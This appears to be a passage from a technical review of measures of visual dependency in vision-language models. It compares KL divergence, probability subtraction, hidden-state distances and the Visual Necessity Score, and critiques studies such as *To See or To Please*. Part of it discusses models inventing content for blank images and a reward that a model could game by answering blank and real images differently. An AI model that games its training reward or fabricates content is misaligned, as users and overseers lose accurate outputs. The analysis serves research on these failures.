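A black picture removes the photograph's content but also gives the model something new to describe. *To See or To Please* replaces the real picture with a black one and measures how much more probable this makes sentences such as "The image is completely black." For the sentence that gained most, the log probability per token rose by an average of 3.55 nats, making each token about 35 times more probable. With a noisy picture and sentences about noise, the average gain was 2.50 nats, or a factor of about 12.

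This can inflate every measure. Suppose the model is asked about the orange with a black picture and assigns "black" a probability of 0.60. It divides the other 0.40 among "orange", "blue" and "green" in the same proportions as with the text alone, giving them 0.36, 0.02 and 0.02. The divergence for the blue orange rises from 2.46 to 3.37 nats. For an ordinary orange, where the photograph leaves the text-only probabilities unchanged, the divergence is 0.92 nats instead of 0, and the probability difference for "orange" is 0.54 instead of 0.

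In general, if the blank picture moves a total probability $s$ to words that the model would never use for a real photograph, and the other words keep their proportions, the divergence rises by

$$-\ln(1 - s)$$

whatever the photograph shows. If $s$ is 0.99, because the model almost always begins by saying that it can't see anything, the increase is 4.6 nats.

For multiple-choice questions, keeping only the answer options and rescaling their probabilities, as Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues do, removes the extra term completely in this example. Longer answers have no equivalent fix, though the problem is probably worst at the first few tokens, where a refusal would begin. Once teacher forcing has supplied "The colour of the orange is", a remark about a blank picture no longer fits the sentence well.

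### Inputs unlike ordinary pictures

Ideally, Q would contain the predictions of a model that lacks the picture. But models learn mostly from ordinary pictures, which doesn't determine what they should predict from random pixels or a uniform grey rectangle. With these inputs, Q may depend on how the model happens to handle unusual images.

Lan and colleagues ran a version of their test that allowed "unknown" as an answer. Gemma-3-12B chose it for 0% of questions with no image, 9% with three quarters of the image black, and 78% with three quarters noise. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 0%, 5% and 81%. Both models answered "unknown" far more often with the noisy image than with no image, even though the noisy image still contained a quarter of the original signal.

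The choice between black and noise also affects comparisons between models. *To See or To Please* calculates its Visual Necessity Score with each reference. Across nine models and 1,000 questions, the two versions had a correlation of 0.896. These are the averages for the five models that scored highest with the black picture:

| Model | Black picture | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.81 | 3.28 |
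| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.70 | 2.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.59 | 2.08 |
| Pixtral-12B | 2.06 | 2.22 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 1.97 | 2.13 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B falls from third place to fifth, and the gap between it and Qwen3-VL-32B grows from 0.22 to 1.20 nats. This can happen despite the high correlation, which is computed over 9,000 pairs of scores. The scores vary mostly because some questions need the picture more than others, so a shift in one model's average hardly affects the correlation. Even with a correlation of 0.896, predicting a single question's noise score from its black score is typically off by about half a nat.

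Refusals do not easily explain the fall. Qwen2.5-VL-72B invented content for 40% of the black pictures but only 9% of the noisy ones. If refusing raises the score, as *To See or To Please* argues, the model's score should have been higher with noise. Whatever the reason, anyone who ranks models by visual dependency should name the reference input, because a difference of a few tenths of a nat may not hold with a different one.

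### Another picture instead of a blank one

An unrelated photograph is an ordinary input, and the model can't ignore it as blank. Using one as the reference tests whether the output depends on what the original image contains, whereas a blank reference tests whether the output changes when there is nothing to see.

The difference is large in an experiment by de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*. They gave models frames from a driving simulator and asked for one of five actions, such as STOP, SLOW or LEFT. They then repeated the request with the same prompt and a different visual input. The table gives the percentage of frames for which the action stayed the same:

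| Model | Grey picture | Noise | No image | Frame from another scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 33 |
| Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner | 22 | 9 | 22 | 48 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

MiniCPM chose SLOW for 142 of the 144 real frames and STOP whenever the frame was grey, noisy or missing. Its actions depend completely on the image when measured against any of these three blank references, but hardly at all when measured against the other scene. It behaves like the invented model described earlier, which says "yes" to every photograph and "no" to a black picture.

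Different blank references can also give different results. SmolVLM, a smaller model, kept the same action for 90% of frames when the picture was grey, but for only 10% when there was no image. De Curtò and colleagues conclude that the presence of an image affected SmolVLM's actions far more than the image's content did.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose STOP for every blank input and for 57 of the 144 real frames. Those matches produce its 40% figure, which doesn't mean that it ignored the road 40% of the time. De Curtò and colleagues point out that its action changed more often when the frame was replaced with another scene than when it was replaced with a blank input. Most of that gap comes from STOP being its most common action. If its actions for two frames were unrelated, they would still match about 34% of the time, close to the observed 33%.

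Their experiment also includes a control in which the real frame is sent twice. Another model, Kimi-K3, repeated its action for only 21% of identical frames, even at the setting that should turn random sampling off. It repeated its action for 23% of frames when they were replaced with grey, so its apparent sensitivity to the grey picture was just inconsistency. The same check would be worthwhile for probabilities from a hosted model.

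*To See or To Please* uses replacement pictures that contain none of the objects the question mentions, but an unrelated picture can also raise the divergence. If a model is shown a photograph of a dog and asked what colour the orange is, it may correctly say that there is no orange, which raises the divergence just as the answer "black" did. A photograph of a different orange would avoid this.

Using several such photographs also brings Q closer to M, the average over possible images. The result depends on whether we average the distributions or the divergences. For the earlier photographs of the ordinary and the blue orange, averaging the two distributions gives M, and the blue orange's divergence from M is 0.46 nats. Averaging its divergences from each photograph's distribution instead gives (2.46 + 0) / 2 = 1.23 nats.

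The choice of reference input can also change which part of an answer appears to depend most on the image. In *To See or To Please*, the divergence in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers peaked on average at token 15 when the reference was a black picture and at token 10 when it was an unrelated picture.

### Editing only part of the picture

A local edit leaves most of the picture intact, so the input is less unusual than a blank picture. But its results can't replace those of a whole-image reference. In Zhang's tests, the scores for blurring the relevant region and for blurring the whole picture had an average rank correlation of only 0.24, ranging from about 0 to 0.65 depending on the model and benchmark.

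How the region is edited seems to matter less than whether you measure the effect of one region or of the whole picture. Blacking out the region instead of blurring it gave the same median of 0.09 nats for Qwen3-VL-8B. Halving or doubling the blur strength mostly preserved the order of the questions, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between settings.

### Which reference works best in training

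Huang and colleagues compared four references by using each to calculate the token scores for VPPO:

- **Blackened patches:** each patch of 14 by 14 pixels has a 50% chance of turning black.
- **Noise:** random values are strong enough to push about half the pixels to their maximum or minimum.
- **Blur:** a blur with a radius of 6 covers the whole picture.
- **Grey:** a uniform grey picture replaces the original.

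They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with each one and tested it on their eight benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy, with the two benchmarks that differed most, Geo3k and We-Math, separated from the rest:

| Reference | All eight | Geo3k | We-Math | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackened patches | 57.5 | 46.5 | 71.5 | 56.9 |
| Noise | 56.5 | 43.9 | 69.8 | 56.4 |
| Blur | 56.4 | 45.4 | 70.0 | 56.0 |
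| Grey | 56.4 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 56.5 |
| No token scores (DAPO) | 55.0 | 41.5 | 68.0 | 55.0 |

Training with any of the four references did better than training without token scores. Blackened patches scored highest by about one point, but more than half of their lead over noise and grey came from Geo3k and We-Math. On the other six benchmarks, they were only 0.4 points ahead of grey.

A one-point gap is enough to rank the references only if repeated training runs with the same reference differ by much less than that. Huang and colleagues report one result for each reference and don't report the spread between runs. They average over eight sampled answers per question, which reduces the randomness in testing but not in training.

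Another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. It varied the number of attempts the model makes at each training question, always using blackened patches. Average accuracy was 56.5% with 5 attempts, 57.5% with 8, 57.4% with 12 and 57.7% with 16. The last three results are close together, which suggests that chance may account for less than a point of the average. But going from 8 attempts to 5 lowered accuracy as much as replacing the patches with noise did, and the We-Math score alone was 71.5 with 8 attempts, 70.2 with 12 and 71.1 with 16.

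Blackened patches also had an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used them in the experiments where they chose other settings, such as the 40% quota of tokens. The evidence slightly favours patches, but we can't use it to rank noise, blur and grey. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best choice may depend on the task.

Their explanation, that missing patches force the model to reason from incomplete visual evidence, is doubtful because in VPPO the model writes its answers with the intact picture. The damaged copy is used only to score the tokens. A more likely explanation is that a half-blackened diagram keeps its general appearance, so the tokens that score high are the ones that depend on details such as a labelled angle.

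The choice of reference also affects training when the divergence is part of the reward, as in PAPO. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* reports that masking 60 to 80% of the patches at random worked best, and that random masks worked better than masks covering the main objects. A completely black image worked less well and made training collapse more likely. The paper's explanation is that a black reference encourages the model to attend to the image regardless of its content. The model could then earn the reward by giving one response to any real image and another to a blank one, as MiniCPM did in the driving test.

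## Experiments that compare the measures

Five studies, including *Entropy Is Not Enough* and one by Huang and colleagues, compare some of the measures by how accurate a model becomes after training, whether its answers are correct, or whether the objects it mentions are in the picture. Another way to compare the measures would be to ask people which words of an answer need the picture and check which measure agrees with them best. None of the five studies tests subtraction, loss-based gain and KL divergence against the same human judgements, though *To See or To Please* includes a human check of its own measure, the Visual Necessity Score.

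### Training guided by subtraction

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with VPPO using three different scores to select the top 40% of tokens and weight the answers. The subtraction score was the probability of the written word with the real image minus its probability with the damaged copy. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Score that guides training | All eight benchmarks | Geo3k | MathVision |
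|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 57.5 | 46.5 | 33.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 56.9 | 45.1 | 32.6 |
| None (DAPO) | 55.0 | 41.5 | 30.5 |
| Probability difference for the written word | 50.3 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Model before training | 38.3 | 37.1 | 18.4 |

With guidance by subtraction, the model scored 4.7 points lower than with no token scores, and it did worse on every benchmark. On Geo3k, a set of geometry problems, it did worse than before training.

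Training on a random 40% of tokens gave 54.8%, so learning from fewer tokens doesn't explain the damage. The random run didn't adjust the weight of whole answers, but that adjustment is small. The damage probably came from which tokens subtraction selects.

The sign of the score is one likely cause. Take the half-hidden animal again, where the photograph made "fox" more likely and "dog" less likely:

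| Word the model writes | Probability difference | k3 estimate | Exact KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| dog | −0.40 | 5.80 | 0.88 |
| fox | 0.40 | 1.31 | 0.88 |

Subtraction ranks "dog" last, although the image affected its probability as much as that of "fox". The k3 estimate, which VPPO probably uses, ranks "dog" first. So the experiment changed both how negative differences are treated and whether logarithms are used, and it may also have changed how many words are compared. Training with the absolute value of the difference would isolate the effect of the sign, and training with total variation over the whole vocabulary would test subtraction without restricting it to one word.

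The fixed quota makes the sign matter more. Suppose that in an answer of 100 tokens, the image makes 8 much more likely and 7 much less likely, and hardly affects the other 85. With a quota of 40, selecting by subtraction takes the 8 and 32 tokens that hardly depend on the image, but none of the 7.

Subtraction also favours words to which the model already gives a high probability, since P − Q can't exceed P. A word with a probability of 0.30 can score at most 0.30. In this kind of training, the gradient on a written word's raw score is proportional to 1 − P, so the model learns very little from a word with a probability of 0.99. This could slow learning, but it wouldn't explain why the Geo3k score fell below its starting point.

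Unstable training might explain the results for subtraction. Huang and colleagues also trained DAPO without its entropy penalty, a term that stops the model's predictions from becoming too random. The average fell to 49.0% and the Geo3k score to 33.8%, both close to the results for subtraction. Huang and colleagues report only final accuracy in their comparison of token scores, so it's unclear whether the subtraction run became unstable in a similar way.

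The reported results cover one training run for each score. The 7.2-point gap between KL divergence and subtraction is too large to be ordinary variation between runs, but it could arise if one run happened to collapse. The result is good evidence against using the signed subtraction score in VPPO. It is much weaker evidence about which score measures visual dependency more accurately, because a score can improve training for other reasons.

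Huang and colleagues also selected tokens by the entropy of P alone, which involves no comparison with a damaged image. Average accuracy was 56.0% with the top 20% of tokens and 55.7% with the top 40%, both above DAPO. Higher accuracy after training therefore doesn't prove that a score measures visual dependency. Selecting the top 40% by KL divergence, without weighting answers, gave 57.1%, so the comparison with the damaged image probably adds something useful.

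### KL against Jensen–Shannon divergence

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, KL divergence scored higher than Jensen–Shannon divergence on seven of the eight benchmarks. All eight tested the same two trained models, so one training run that turned out slightly better by chance could have raised most of the scores together. Huang and colleagues argue that KL divergence did better because it measures information gain, and that Jensen–Shannon divergence is only a symmetric distance, but Jensen–Shannon divergence is also a form of mutual information.

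*Entropy Is Not Enough* found the opposite order. Its training method, VEPO, compares the real image with a noisy copy and calculates both the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the absolute change in entropy at each token. It rescales each to run from 0 to 1 within the answer and combines them so that a high value of either one gives a high score. It then multiplies the result by the entropy of P, also rescaled, and learns from the top 20% of tokens. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven benchmarks:

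| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.8 |
| KL divergence instead of Jensen–Shannon | 58.1 |
| Counting only cases where the image lowers entropy | 58.0 |
| No token selection | 57.1 |
| Without Jensen–Shannon divergence | 56.1 |
| Without the entropy change | 56.1 |

The two methods may suit different measures. In VEPO, a single token with a KL divergence of 6 nats would push a token at 0.5 nats down to about 0.08 on the rescaled range, and the entropy change would then dominate the combined score. Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, so extreme values distort the rescaled values less. VPPO selects tokens by rank, so the size of the highest token's lead doesn't affect the selection.

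The gaps between KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.6 points in one study and 0.8 in the other, could also be due to chance. In a preliminary experiment on a smaller dataset, *Entropy Is Not Enough* trained nine setups three times each. Two runs of the same setup usually differed by a few tenths of a point, but in one setup they differed by 0.8. (The paper labels much smaller numbers as standard deviations, but they are variances.) Both gaps are larger than the usual difference between runs but within the range of those differences.

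VEPO's results are also sensitive to small adjustments. Accuracy was 57.5% with nine tenths of the weight on Jensen–Shannon divergence and one tenth on the entropy change, and 56.1% with all the weight on Jensen–Shannon divergence. It would be unwise to choose between the two divergences on this evidence, because such a small change in weighting lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

The version that counts tokens only when the image lowers their entropy is a second test of ignoring negative scores. It reduced performance by 0.8 points, much less than in VPPO. This version ignores tokens where the image makes the model *less* certain, so the drop, if it isn't chance, supports counting them. *Entropy Is Not Enough* explains the drop by saying that tokens whose entropy falls when the model sees the image are informative too, but this is backwards, since by the paper's own definition those are the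 tokens this version counts.

The paper also retrained several earlier methods on its own data. VPPO scored 58.2%, compared with 57.1% for training without token selection. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50.3% and 50.0%. Using KL divergence to guide training helped again, but by less than the 2.5 points Huang and colleagues found for the 7-billion-parameter model. Selecting tokens by entropy alone improved accuracy in their experiments but lowered it by 0.6 points in this paper.

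### How far entropy and divergence select the same tokens

*Entropy Is Not Enough* also compares the token scores without any training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote answers of up to 256 tokens, and the study selected the top 20% of tokens by the entropy of P and the top 20% by Jensen–Shannon divergence. The high-entropy set contained 59% of the high-divergence set and a similar share of the tokens with the largest absolute entropy change.

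The paper emphasises the 41% that entropy missed. Some of these are words such as numbers read from a diagram, which the model is certain of with the image but would be unsure of without it. However, 59% is a considerable overlap, since two unrelated selections of 20% would share only 20% of their tokens.

Part of the overlap probably comes from tokens that neither score would select. For example, the second half of a long word is nearly certain with or without the image, so its entropy and divergence are both close to zero. If 40% of tokens were like this and the scores were otherwise unrelated, the selections would still share a third of their tokens.

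These figures are for the entropy of P, which needs only one run of the model. They don't measure how often the entropy *change* and the divergence select the same tokens, which is the comparison that matters for the two meanings of information gain.

### Changes inside the model

All the measures so far compare word probabilities, which a model computes only at the end. Before that, it passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compares the hidden states with and without the image, using a distance that depends on the angle between the two lists.

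In the ten models they studied, the distance began to separate two groups of questions from a certain layer onwards. It grew more for questions whose answer changed when the image was missing than for the others. Their measure, Total Visual Integration, is the average distance from that layer to the last. For two models, they calculated its rank correlation with whether the answer was correct, and did the same for two simpler measures:

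| Model and benchmark | Hidden-state distance | Output divergence | Attention to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VLind-Bench | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ViLP | 0.63 | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| InternVL3-8B, VLind-Bench | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3-8B, ViLP | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

The hidden-state distance had the highest correlation in every row. Its lead over output divergence was large on VLind-Bench, smaller for Qwen on ViLP, and negligible for InternVL3 on ViLP. "Output divergence" here is a general term for a difference between final outputs, so the result may not hold for KL divergence.

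On VLind-Bench, a correct answer is an unusually good sign that the model used the picture. The pictures contradict common knowledge, and Long and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions to which the answer is always "yes", such as "Is the Statue of Liberty holding a sword?" The language prior favors "no", so a model usually has to use the picture to answer correctly. On ordinary questions, models can often answer correctly without the picture, and a good measure of visual dependency should give those answers a low score. Even on ViLP, Long and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered some questions correctly with a low score, apparently through prior knowledge or luck.

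The advantage doesn't seem to come just from averaging over several layers. Long and colleagues also converted the hidden states at each layer into word probabilities and measured how much the image changed them. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two such measures had correlations of −0.17 and −0.23 on VLind-Bench, and 0.29 on ViLP. This test of probabilities is somewhat unfair, because a model learns to convert only its last layer's hidden states into words, and the same conversion may work badly for earlier layers.

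In a more direct test, Long and colleagues paired random photographs with text-only questions about everyday knowledge, which needed no picture. The average hidden-state distance was lower than on ordinary visual questions. They didn't measure output divergence on the same pairs. Doing so would have compared the two measures without relying on correct answers.

They also applied a method that makes Qwen2.5-VL-7B attend more to the image. The hidden-state measure rose from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.3%. A large change inside the model may therefore have little effect on its answers, which is a drawback of using hidden states to measure how far the image changed the answer. In the sign-language study, a similar angle between hidden states received only a small negative weight.

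### Detecting hallucinated words

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, tested a point-wise measure on captions for 50 photographs. Their "contrastive grounding score" is the difference between a word's log-probability given the image and its log-probability when zeros replace all the visual features. They used it to detect words for objects that weren't in the photographs. The AUC was 0.588 for their score, 0.380 for entropy and 0.401 for the model's confidence (chance is 0.5).

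On 100 photographs, the AUC was 0.574, and the average score was 0.185 for hallucinated words and 0.211 for the rest.

Such a small difference is of little practical use. Among the tenth of words with the lowest scores, 1.6% were hallucinated, compared with about 1.2% of all words, so someone checking that group would find that almost all of them were not hallucinations.

The grounding score also did not clearly beat entropy and confidence. Both of these signals had AUCs below 0.5, meaning that they ranked words in the wrong order more often than not. Reversing a signal changes its AUC to 1 minus the original value, which would give entropy 0.620 and confidence 0.599, both slightly above the grounding score. Confirming the reversed direction would require new photographs, but on these 50 the two signals carried at least as much information about hallucinations as the grounding score did.

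Zhao and colleagues attribute the modest AUC to the rarity of hallucinated words, which made up only 115 of the 9,397 words in the larger test. Rarity makes an AUC less precise but doesn't bias it towards 0.5. If we treat the words as independent, the 95% interval for the AUC in the larger test is roughly 0.52 to 0.63.

The choice of comparison words is a more serious problem. The 9,397 words average 94 per photograph, about the length of a whole caption, so the "grounded" group evidently includes words such as "the" and "of". These words hardly depend on the image, so they score near zero, which makes hallucinated objects harder to pick out. Comparing hallucinated objects only with real ones would be a fairer test.

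Averaging the scores over each caption worked even worse, with an AUC of 0.464 for detecting captions that contained a hallucination. One invented object has little effect on the mean score of a long caption.

Yet with a decoding method based on this score, LLaVA-1.5 scored 3.55 on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions on which a GPT model judges the answers. It scored at most 1.69 with the seven alternatives. Zhao and colleagues warn that the judge may have favoured the method's cautious answers. The method improved captions only slightly. An absent object was mentioned in 53.0% of them, compared with 56.2% for ordinary beam search and 50.5% for the best alternative. As with VPPO, success in an application is weak evidence that the underlying score measures what its name suggests.

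### Weighting a model's uncertainty

To estimate how uncertain an answer is, Hoche and colleagues weight each word by its share of the answer's total Jensen–Shannon divergence. In a ten-word answer where "blue" has a divergence of 0.46 nats and the other nine words have 0.002 each, "blue" gets 96% of the weight, compared with 10% in a plain average.

They began with a pilot study on OKVQA, a question-answering benchmark. The hidden states with and without the image differed more for correct and confident answers than for incorrect and uncertain ones, as Long and colleagues also found. The size of this effect depended on the model, so they combined the divergence with a second set of weights, based on each word's attention to the image. They conclude that the combined method "often improves upon" existing ways of estimating uncertainty from single tokens. Since the method uses both kinds of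 weight, its success doesn't show how much the divergence contributes, or whether the divergence works better than subtraction would.

The weighting also can't correct the failure that Hoche and colleagues illustrate with the example of a blue orange. Suppose the model ignores the picture and answers "orange" with a probability of 0.95, which gives that word a surprise of 0.05 nats. A weighted average can't exceed the highest value it includes, so if the other words are equally predictable, the answer will look certain whatever the weights are.

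## The Visual Necessity Score and what a high score shows

In *To See or To Please* (released in March 2026, last revised that November), Rui Hong and Shuxue Quan make the most direct case for KL divergence over subtraction. Their Visual Necessity Score uses the KL divergence, takes a black picture as the reference, and counts only the highest 30% of positions. They say they follow the intuition of information gain, for which they cite Kullback and Leibler. They object that "simple probability subtraction", which they attribute to Hamidullah and colleagues, "discards distributional shape".

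### Where the contrast comes from

Information gain in Kullback and Leibler's sense is the KL divergence, which they introduced. Entropy reduction would be an alternative measure.

"Subtraction" describes only part of the method Hamidullah and colleagues used in their sign-language study. They also used log-probabilities, hidden states and attention, and the plain probability differences added very little to their final score.

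The objection about shape applies to the study's probability measures, because each uses only the word the model wrote. It applies less to the study's best-performing score, which also included the entropy of P and so used the whole distribution. The objection also matters little for the 350 yes-or-no questions among the 1,000 in Hong and Quan's own test, because yes and no are the only words to compare.

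Hong and Quan report no experiment that compares KL divergence with probability differences. They could run one with little extra work, because they had people compare 150 pairs of responses to photographs and black pictures. Calculating the probability differences for the same responses would show which measure agrees better with those people's judgments.

### Three scores and four categories

The Visual Necessity Score is one of three scores that Hong and Quan use to classify a model's behaviour on each question. The other two are differences between log-probabilities. Let $S(a)$ be the average log-probability per token of a sentence $a$.

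*Latent Anomaly Detection* uses six fixed sentences, such as "The image is completely black." The score is the largest rise in $S$ among the six when the black picture replaces the photograph.

The *Competition Score* compares two sentences under the black picture, the model's own response and the most probable of the six fixed sentences:

$$\text{Competition Score} = S(\text{response}) - S(\text{best fixed sentence})$$

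A positive value means that the model's own response was more probable per token. Earlier versions of the paper used this score to decide whether the model had refused to answer. The current version has another language model read the response instead.

The current rules produce four categories. The table gives their shares among 9,000 pairs of a model and a question:

| Category | Anomaly score | Visual Necessity Score | Response to the black picture | Share |
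|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | 1.5 or less | Not used | Not used | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Above 1.5 | 1.0 or less | Not used | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Above 1.5 | Above 1.0 | Invents content | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Above 1.5 | Above 1.0 | Does not invent content | 47.8% |

*Sycophancy* here means answering a question about a black picture as if there were something to see, although the word usually means telling people what they want to hear. The label describes only the response to the black picture, so the same model's answer to the photograph may be correct and well supported.

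The pairs come from nine open models, each tested on the same 1,000 questions. These were the 350 yes-or-no questions from POPE, 250 about spatial relations, 250 that required outside knowledge and 150 about counting. With the photographs, the models answered between 66.9% and 75.8% of the questions correctly.

The name of the first category, perceptual blindness, is misleading. Hong and Quan define it as a failure to distinguish a black picture from a natural one, and 42.8% of Molmo2-4B's pairs fall into it. But they also trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of all nine models, and these distinguished black pictures from photographs with at least 99% accuracy, so Molmo2's hidden states did encode the difference. A low anomaly score shows only that the black picture did little to make the fixed sentences more probable.

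The choice of sentences also affects how many pairs count as perceptual blindness. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share would be 0.3% if "The image is completely black." were the only sentence, and 96.3% if the only sentence were "I cannot determine the answer from this image." The full set of six is much more stable because the score uses whichever sentence gained most. Replacing all six with paraphrases left at least 95% of the labels unchanged in each of the three models tested.

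### A threshold based on a percentile

Hong and Quan set the Visual Necessity Score's threshold at 1.0 because this was close to the 25th percentile of their scores. The value has no special meaning in information theory. The percentile fits the first seven models they tested, for which about 26% of scores were 1.0 or less. The two Qwen3 models they added later have few low scores, so across all nine models the threshold is at about the 21st percentile.

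Setting the threshold at a percentile fixes in advance roughly how many pairs can count as language shortcuts, so the overall share of 18.6% mostly depends on that choice. The share would be 7.0% at a threshold of 0.5 and 47.7% at 2.0. Differences between models are more informative. The share was 39.8% for Phi-3.5-Vision and 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

The threshold is also hard to reach for some short answers. Suppose a model answers only "yes" or "no". It gives each a probability of 0.50 when shown a black picture and is certain of "yes" when shown the photograph. The divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the answer would count as a language shortcut even though the photograph settled the question. When the photograph makes the model certain, the score exceeds 1.0 only if the model gave that answer a probability below 0.37 with the black picture.

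Hong and Quan acknowledge that their thresholds may not suit other datasets. When they tested Pixtral-12B on HallusionBench, 66.5% of pairs were above both thresholds, compared with 79.9% on the original questions. They then moved the thresholds to the same percentiles as before, and the share rose to 79.0%. This rise had to happen, because thresholds at the same percentiles will put about the same share of pairs in each category as before, whatever the model does. Hong and Quan nonetheless present it as restoring the result.

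### What the score tracks

For the human check, Hong and Quan recruited two adults without a background in computer science. Each saw the photograph, the black picture, the question and the model's two responses, but no scores or model names. Hong and Quan asked them, among other things, whether the two responses gave the same final answer. If the response to the black picture gave no answer, that counted as a change.

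For pairs on which the two people agreed, the Visual Necessity Score separated changed answers from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.749. This is reasonable evidence that the score tracks changes in the model's answers, though the sample was unusual. It had 50 pairs from each of three categories, so perceptual blindness made up a third of the sample but under 6% of all pairs. Since 86% of the pairs in that category came from Molmo2-4B, that model probably supplied about a third of the sample.

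The score doesn't reliably show whether the final answer changed. If the probability of "yes" is 0.55 with the photograph and 0.45 with the black picture, the most probable answer changes, but the divergence is only 0.02 nats. The score can also be high when the final answer stays the same. One model correctly said that the fruit in a photograph probably came from a grocery store. Given a black picture, it gave the same answer, "as indicated by the presence of a grocery bag". The score was above 1.0, and Hong and Quan cite this as an example of visual sycophancy.

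A low score can also be ambiguous. A model was asked whether there were skis in a photograph that had none. It answered "No, there are no skis in the image", and gave the same answer for the black picture. Both answers are true, so a model that interpreted both pictures correctly would have given them too, but Hong and Quan classify the model's repeated answer as a language shortcut.

The score is a poor predictor of whether the model answers correctly when shown the photograph. Over the 9,000 pairs, its correlation with correctness was 0.09, and its AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones was 0.56. The anomaly score did about as badly (0.08 and 0.55).

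Even so, Hong and Quan found the score useful for deciding which questions a model should leave unanswered. They ranked each model's 1,000 answers by score and kept only the higher-scoring half. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 points, from 71.3% to 75.4%. Ranking by the anomaly score raised it by 2.4 points, and keeping a random half lowered it by 0.2.

This gain is consistent with the weak correlation. If the answers with higher scores were right 75.4% of the time, those with lower scores were right about 67% of the time. Discarding the lower-scoring answers would avoid some errors, but about two thirds of them would have been correct. The benefit also varied by model, with accuracy rising by 9.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and falling by about 1 point for Llama-3.2-11B, Phi-3.5-Vision and Pixtral-12B. The model's own confidence is a useful baseline for comparison because it needs no second run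 and was usually the best predictor of errors in Zhang's tests.

### The same score for a refusal and an invention

Suppose two models both see the photograph of the blue orange and give the same probabilities for its colour. When the picture is black, model A guesses "orange" and model B says that the colour is unclear:

| Next token | Photograph, both models | Black picture, model A | Black picture, model B |
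|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| orange | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| unclear | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The KL divergence is 2.46 nats for both models, and the probability difference for "blue" is 0.85 for both, so neither measure distinguishes them. KL divergence uses the whole distribution but reduces the comparison to one number, so it doesn't show which words would have been most probable without the photograph.

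The difference matters to users because model A gives a made-up answer, while model B's answer is that the colour isn't visible. Telling them apart requires a second test that checks the model's output when the picture is black.

### Refusals counted as sycophancy

Hong and Quan's framework has always had a second test, but it didn't work in earlier versions. Those versions counted a response as visual sycophancy whenever the Competition Score was above zero, on the assumption that the model had chosen an invented answer over a refusal. That assumption fails when the response is itself a refusal.

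Suppose a model receives a black picture and writes "The image you provided is completely black, with no visible objects or details." This response might have an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, compared with −2.3 for the fixed sentence "The image is completely black." The Competition Score is then 2.0, so this honest refusal would count as sycophancy under the old rule.

This would happen almost every time, because under greedy decoding the model's own wording will nearly always be more probable per token than a sentence someone else wrote. In the human check, the average Competition Score was 2.20 for responses that gave a definite answer and 1.99 for those that gave none.

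The old rule therefore detected no refusals, and an earlier version's abstract concluded that training had eliminated refusal as an outcome. That version also contained strong evidence against this conclusion. It classified 98.9% of Qwen3-VL-32B's pairs as visual sycophancy, but the language model that judged the responses flagged invented content for only 1.1% of the black pictures.

Hong and Quan had also checked whether the result depended on the cutoff for the Competition Score. They found no refusals at any cutoff from −1 to 0 and only about 11% at a cutoff of 1, and took this as support for their conclusion. But changing the cutoff couldn't reveal the mistake, because the score didn't measure whether the response was a refusal.

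The correction reduced visual sycophancy from 75.9% of all pairs to 28.1%. (An earlier abstract gave 72.9%, which matches the average without Qwen3-VL-32B.) The other 47.8% became robust refusals, now the largest category. The KL divergences did not change. The table shows the effect on four models, with shares in percent:

| Model | Mean Visual Necessity Score | Sycophancy, old rule | Sycophancy, new rule | Refusal, new rule |
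|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.70 | 96.6 | 3.8 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.59 | 95.3 | 40.1 | 55.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 2.06 | 79.9 | 71.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.75 | 72.4 | 25.5 | 46.9 |

Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had almost the same mean score, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B was about ten times as likely to invent content while scoring above both thresholds.

The correction also undermines an earlier finding that larger and newer Qwen models were more sycophantic. Sycophancy still rises from the 7-billion-parameter to the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, but it is far lower in both Qwen3 models. Across all nine models, the more accurate ones tended to refuse more often.

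The new labels match human judgement better. The two readers agreed on 25 of the responses that the new rule labels as visual sycophancy, and judged that 20 of these gave a definite answer with no hint that anything was wrong with the picture. Under the old rule, the figure was 20 out of 45.

However, a model can behave differently with a black picture than with other uninformative pictures. When Hong and Quan used noise instead of a black picture, visual sycophancy fell from 71.8% to 33.5% for Pixtral-12B but rose from 25.5% to 46.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

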